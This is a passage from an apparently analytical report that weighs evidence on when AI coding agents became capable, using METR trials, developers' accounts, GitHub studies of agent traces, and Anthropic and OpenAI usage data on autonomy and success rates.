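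METR calls its data an unreliable signal, mainly because of who took part and which tasks they submitted. More developers than before said they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One avoided submitting issues that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. AI halves the time on five of them and makes no difference to the rest, so it saves a quarter of the total time. If the developer submits only the five tasks that AI doesn't speed up, the trial will show no saving.

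Other problems made the figures harder to interpret:

- Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them.
- Some worked on something else while an agent ran, and so couldn't say how long a task had taken.
- Some produced work of different quality with AI, for example with more tests or documentation.

METR thinks that AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, and that its new estimates are probably too low, but it doesn't say by how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, used the public data to explore how large the effect might be. AI saved 6% of the time over the whole sample, 12% on tasks where the developer had expected to save at least an hour, and an estimated 25% for the developer who gained most. TFD then assumed that half the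 tasks and developers were missing, and that the missing ones resembled those with the largest gains. Under those assumptions, AI saved about 20% of the time. TFD chose assumptions that favour a large effect but had no data on the missing work, so the true figure could still be higher.

Even a 20% time saving is small compared with the change Karpathy described, in which agents went from not working to working. The trial covers months before and after Opus 4.5, so an average over the whole period could hide a late jump. Agents can also write most of the code without saving much time. A trial that times planned tasks also leaves out projects that nobody would otherwise have started, which Karpathy considered the main benefit.

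The refusals were themselves evidence of change. Because they didn't want to work without AI, developers turned down paid work on tasks of their own choosing. Giving up money is a stronger sign than writing an enthusiastic post. But it shows what developers preferred or expected, not how much they gained, and such expectations had been badly wrong in the first trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers gave up less money by refusing.

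If METR had published a monthly count of refusals from August 2025, the count might have been one of the better early signals. Instead, the public learned of the refusals in February 2026, after many programmers had changed how they worked.

### Better models, free time or a personal threshold

The reports of a jump have at least three possible explanations, and each predicts something different about who noticed it and when.

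If better models caused the abrupt change, people already using agents should have noticed it soon after the releases, as Ford and Karpathy did. METR's tests also support this explanation, since Opus 4.5 had about twice GPT-5's time horizon. So does Crawshaw's view that scaffolds had barely improved, although addyo partly credits better tools and working methods. But other close observers, including Crawshaw and at first Willison, saw nothing so abrupt, which weakens the explanation.

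If the cause was free time, people who had been too busy or too doubtful to try agents should have changed their minds around the holidays. The Pragmatic Engineer describes this happening. Its writer used the winter break to add features he had put off for months, and found that Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 did "amazing jobs" on medium-sized tasks. Hughes's hackathon had a similar effect. Antirez, a programmer whom Ball quotes, urged people to test the tools for weeks instead of five minutes, which few could do in an ordinary month.

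Developers also had a Christmas break in 2024, just after Devin went on general sale, but the customers who tried it that winter mostly reported failures. Time off can explain why many people discovered capable agents in the same two weeks, but not why the agents were capable. It can also inflate first impressions. Willison (2026) admits in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes* that he and others got "a little bit over-excited" over the holidays, and that he has since quietly retired many of his projects from those weeks.

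The third possibility is that agents improved steadily and each developer began to delegate once they passed a personal threshold of reliability. In that case the dates should be spread out, with the people doing the easiest work to delegate changing first:

| Developer | When the change came |
|---|---|
| Ronacher | By June 2025 |
| bhardwajrish | About June 2025 |
| Ford | November 2025 |
| Tornhill | Late 2025 |
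| Hughes | Late 2025 |
| Karpathy | November to December 2025 |
| levon003 | 12–16 January 2026 |
| Crawshaw | Gradually, February 2025 to February 2026 |

The dates of these accounts span more than half a year, but half of them fall in the last weeks of 2025. That cluster is probably less striking than it looks, because many of the accounts come from Willison's collection of posts about a November inflection, which naturally gathers people who agree that there was one. By November 2026, Willison was counting three inflection points in 12 months. If improvement keeps looking sudden every few months, that is probably partly because people notice it in bursts.

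The evidence best fits steady improvement with an unusually large step in late November, when the tools became good enough for many people at about the same time. Over the holidays, people who had not been paying attention began to try them. On 27 December the post *Are We In A Coding Overhang?* suggested that the tools could already do more than most people were using them for. Ronacher was delegating nearly everything six months before many others tried, which supports this. But he was working at a new company, which is easier than maintaining a million lines of old code, so others' slowness to notice explains only part of the delay.

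### How much warning the trial removed

METR published its trial in July 2025, about five months before coding agents became capable in December. Someone who read METR's time-horizon report in March and believed the faster trend had nine months' warning, but they lost the last five if the trial then persuaded them that useful agents were still far off. Someone who followed only controlled experiments had no warning, because the next result came out in February 2026.

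The trial didn't justify that conclusion. It tested people working with AI on large projects they knew well, and Becker and colleagues wrote that AI might well greatly speed up work on small new projects. Their data ended in June. If the time horizon doubled every four months, it would grow about fourfold between the middle of the trial and December.

The trial also fits METR's time-horizon measurements better than it appears to. The issues took two hours on average, but the developers already knew the code. In METR's earlier small test, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, so the same work might take a newcomer 10 to 36 hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's time horizon was under an hour. If that doubled every four months, agents would reach a 50% chance of completing such tasks between about April and November 2026. The ratio comes from only a few issues, but it suggests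 that these developers would be among the last who could hand over whole tasks.

The paper also described early tests on some of the same projects, in which agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet could often write the core of a fix but left out documentation or tests, or missed style requirements. Becker and colleagues called this immense progress over one or two years, and wrote that if it continued, "we may soon see significant speedup in this setting". That warning turned out to be a better guide to the next six months than the 19% slowdown.

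## Records of how coding agents were used

Developers' accounts depend on memory, and METR's second trial lost many of the people who relied on agents most and many of the tasks where agents helped most. Usage records avoid both problems because agents leave traces in shared code and AI companies log what their products do. These records show that people took up agents throughout 2025 and relied on them more heavily from that winter, but researchers and companies published nearly all the figures in 2026.

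### Finding agents' traces on GitHub

Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents. Each project had at least 10 stars, 5,000 lines of code and 100 commits, and had been active in the summer of 2025. The researchers looked for four kinds of trace:

- files that configure an agent or give it standing instructions, such as CLAUDE.md
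- commits that name an agent as author or co-author
- branches (separate lines of work) with names that an agent typically chooses
- pull requests labelled with an agent's name

When a developer asks Claude Code to fix a bug and commit the fix, by default it adds a line to the commit message naming Claude as co-author, and the search finds that line. If the developer turns that setting off or commits the fix by hand, the commit looks like human work, and the search can detect the project only through some other trace.

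The researchers also checked each project's .gitignore file, which lists files that developers keep out of the shared code. A developer who excludes CLAUDE.md probably has one. On 21 February 2026 the search found:

| Evidence of an agent | Projects | Share of all projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent files in the project | 12,861 | 10.05% |
| Agent files mentioned only in .gitignore | 2,606 | 2.04% |
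| No agent files, but commits traced to an agent | 12,951 | 10.12% |
| Any of these | 28,418 | 22.20% |

Robbes and colleagues' higher estimate, 28.66%, allows for agent use that the searches missed. Only 61% of the projects with agent files also had commits traced to an agent. If the commit search misses the same proportion of users among projects without such files, about 21,200 of those projects use agents, rather than the 12,951 it found. The researchers call this a very rough approximation.

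These percentages count any project that has tried an agent even once. Among projects with some agent commits and at least ten commits since adoption, the median share of commits made with an agent was 6.7%. A file can also stay in a project long after a brief trial. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a later census of such files, warns that they don't show whether anyone uses an agent.

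Robbes and colleagues still think they undercounted. They examined the 500 projects with the largest drops to zero in the share of commits made by agents. Half of these projects had added or edited agent files after the drop, which suggests that their developers were still using agents but hiding the traces. The study also leaves out private company code, where employers may pay for heavier use.

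Counting only one kind of trace can miss most of an agent's activity. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) searched a collection of more than 180 million repositories. A search for commits with Claude Code's own account as the author found 28,154 up to November 2025. Searching commit messages as well brought the total to 850,157, so the author search alone had found only 3.3% of them. Codex works mostly through pull requests, and the commit search found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories where another dataset had recorded pull requests from Codex.

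### Adoption before and after December

The first version of *Agentic Much?*, published in January 2026, estimated that 15.85% to 22.60% of projects had adopted agents by the end of October 2025. By the lower estimates, about 70% of the adoption found in February had happened by then, before Anthropic released Opus 4.5. This figure is approximate because the two versions used slightly different samples and methods.

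Adoption sped up at the end of February 2025, when Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, and again in mid-May, when several competitors appeared. It slowed between September and December, then rose sharply at the start of 2026. In *Agentic Very Much! Adoption of Coding Agent in New GitHub Projects*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) reran the search in early April 2026 and found traces in 26.46% of the older projects. The lower estimate had therefore risen by about three percentage points a month since February, compared with about two a month from March to October 2025.

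This record was a mixed warning sign of the change reported in December. Most of the projects that had tried agents by February had first done so before that change. But adoption slowed in the autumn, just before programmers began handing over more of their work. Part of the slowdown may come from the sample, because the researchers fixed their list of projects in August 2025, and any project that later became inactive could no longer adopt an agent.

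The share of work done by agents fits the developers' accounts better. Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one commit traced to an agent between December 2025 and April 2026. They found that agents' share of commits, excluding those by ordinary bots, rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. This probably exaggerates how much existing users increased their reliance on agents, because a project that first used an agent in March is in the sample from the start and lowers the December figure.

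Agents were much more common in new projects. In their June 2026 study, Robbes and colleagues searched 12,794 projects created after 29 August 2025 and estimated that 71.83% to 76.15% used agents. The median share of agent commits was close to 30%, compared with about 10% in the older projects. The selection rules probably inflate the difference. A project less than eight months old needed 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code to qualify, which is easier to reach with an agent. Many of the new projects were also tools for AI agents, built by people likely to use agents themselves.

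Even so, the difference between young and old projects supports the view that agents suit new code better than old code. In the original sample, about 26% of the youngest projects contained or mentioned agent files, compared with 8% of those more than about a decade old. Large projects were more likely than small ones to have agent files, but agents made a smaller share of the commits in large projects. A large project can have these files because one contributor uses an agent, while everyone else works as before.

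*Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of GitHub searches run on 20 October 2025. A search for the email address that Claude Code adds to its commits returned about 2.7 million matches, and one for Codex's branch names returned 2.1 million. Anyone could have run the same searches without waiting for published studies. Repeating them monthly would have shown the growth, but not how difficult the work was or how much of it a person had corrected.

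### How long Claude Code works between prompts

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (18 February 2026) measured how long Claude Code works before it stops. Each stretch of work, called a turn, ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts it.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes at the start of October 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January.

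This increase was smooth across model releases. Anthropic argues that the length should have jumped with each release if better models were the only cause. It suggests that experienced users were also coming to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious tasks, while the product improved. It concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning models can handle more autonomy than users give them.

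One objection is that a trend in the longest 0.1% of turns is weak evidence about ordinary use. If the share of turns lasting more than 45 minutes rises from one in 2,000 to one in 1,000, the 99.9th percentile reaches 45 minutes, although only one more turn in 2,000 is that long. A few enthusiasts who leave agents running could produce the whole trend. However, the longest turns grew while new users were arriving quickly. New users tend to give agents less freedom, which would have pulled the figure down.

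The figure fell after mid-January. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and because people returned from holiday projects to more tightly defined work. The newsletter Latent Space reported that the figure recovered when Opus 4.6 came out. That weakens the argument from smooth growth, because better models would produce a recovery at a release. It also suggests that the January peak was partly due to the holidays.

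Anthropic also argues for an overhang by comparing these turns with METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Opus 4.5. Anthropic acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because time horizons are measured in human working time. If an agent works five times as fast as a person, a 45-minute turn covers almost four hours of human work, which is close to METR's figure. Users also have good reason to give a model shorter tasks than those it completes only half the time, since they have to deal with the failures.

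The behaviour of experienced users is better evidence. People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for people with around 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they had switched from approving each action to watching and stepping in. Some of the difference may arise because people who never trust the product are less likely to reach 750 sessions. But it makes sense that learning when to trust an agent takes time, and a new model can't remove that delay.

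Anthropic also examined its own employees' sessions. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This usage record comes closest to showing agents becoming more reliable before programmers elsewhere changed their habits. However, Claude judged both the difficulty of the tasks and whether they succeeded, and a doubling doesn't show whether the final rate was high. The record's late release limited its value as a warning even more, since the public first saw it in February 2026.

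A larger study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), followed in June and covered about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. A typical session had about four turns, and each prompt led to around ten actions, such as reading a file or running a command. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Most users were therefore still directing the work in short exchanges rather than handing over a whole project.

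The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19% over those seven months. Agents may have been making fewer mistakes, or people may have been using them for more kinds of work. The share would also have fallen this much if the number of fixing sessions had stayed the same while total sessions grew by about 74%. Writing and data analysis did grow, from about 10% of sessions to 20%.

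The study counted a session as a verified success if a model judged that the user had achieved the goal and there was hard evidence, such as passing tests or a matching commit. Users with at least an intermediate understanding of the task had verified success in 28% to 33% of sessions and at least partial success in 91% to 92%. The gap is partly due to work that leaves no such evidence. Anthropic excluded sessions that run without a person present, which make up a substantial share of use and may include some of the longest jobs.

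### Unaided work at OpenAI

OpenAI's estimates of how often agents completed two-to-four-hour research tasks without help are more direct evidence on whether work lasting several hours was routine. The estimates were 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October. Extending that growth backwards gives about 13% for December 2025 if the rate rose by equal steps, or 17% if it rose by equal proportions. This is a rough guide, but unless the success rate fell sharply between December and March, most such tasks still needed human help at the end of 2025, even at a leading AI company.

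In the six months before OpenAI's September 2026 report, more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, according to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*. An agent that needs help once during a day's work may still save a programmer most of that day. So it is fair to say that by the end of 2025 many programmers routinely gave agents long tasks, but not that agents routinely finished them alone.

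The success charts in that September report may also overstate how often the agents succeeded. The Rundown AI notes that the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. If an agent succeeds at 40 tasks, fails at 40 and has uncertain outcomes on 20, its success rate is 50% when the uncertain tasks are left out and 40% when they are counted as failures.

Even at OpenAI, heavy use of coding agents did not begin as soon as they were released. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that ChatGPT remained the company's default AI tool for work during the first few months after it released Codex in spring 2025. By November 2026, some of OpenAI's researchers were using up to $23,000 worth of coding agents in a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

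### More code than finished software

Recorded activity can rise much faster than the amount of useful software. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit made with an agent added 31 lines, compared with 11 for a human commit. Counting lines would therefore make an agent look almost three times as productive as a human who made the same number of commits.

In work that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang compared coding activity with what reached users. AI raised coding activity by up to 180%, but software releases by only 30%, and downloads didn't rise to match. At the top of that range, developers did more than twice as much coding per release. Some of the extra work may have gone into better releases or private projects not meant for release. It may also have been delayed at stages that agents sped up less, such as deciding what to build and checking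 that it works.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, from July 2026, followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered its developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed didn't rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously worse. But developers under such an order have a reason to split their work into smaller pull requests, and the count doesn't measure how much more the company's customers got.

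Public code provides similar evidence about quality. Khosravani and Mockus found that developers reversed 1.1% of Claude Code's commits, compared with 1.6% of human commits in the same projects. This is only weak evidence, because bad code can stay in a project for years, but it suggests that developers were not quickly discarding most of what agents wrote.

OpenAI's research shows why coding agents' effect on output is hard to isolate. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, and the increase correlated with greater use of Codex. But researchers also had much more computing power, which would have let them run more experiments anyway. eWeek points out that OpenAI hasn't shown that agents running for three times as long produce three times as much science.

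### Which records moved first

The order of events looks different depending on whether one goes by when people's behaviour changed or when the figures came out:

| Record | When it changed | When the public saw it | Relation to December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub searches for agents' traces | Growing by October 2025 | Available at any time | Led |
| Share of projects with agent traces | Mainly March to October 2025, faster again in early 2026 | January 2026 | Led, but published late |
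| Success on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks | August to December 2025 | February 2026 | Led slightly, but published late |
| Longest Claude Code turns | October 2025 to January 2026 | February 2026 | Moved with it |
| Agents' share of commits | December 2025 to March 2026 | June 2026 | Moved with it, then continued |
| Unaided success at OpenAI | March to October 2026 | November 2026 | Lagged |

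The change in software releases is harder to date, because the studies compare how much activity and output rose without showing when. They suggest that finished products changed less than programmers' habits did, and probably later.

The GitHub searches were the only leading indicators available in time. They were better evidence than AutoGPT's stars in 2023, because a commit shows that somebody used an agent to change code, while a star may show only curiosity. But the searches counted easy and difficult changes alike. Agents' share of commits in a fixed set of projects would have been more informative, because it would have shown how much people who had already tried agents were coming to rely on them. Researchers could have published that figure monthly in 2025 from public commit histories, although they would have missed agents that left no trace.
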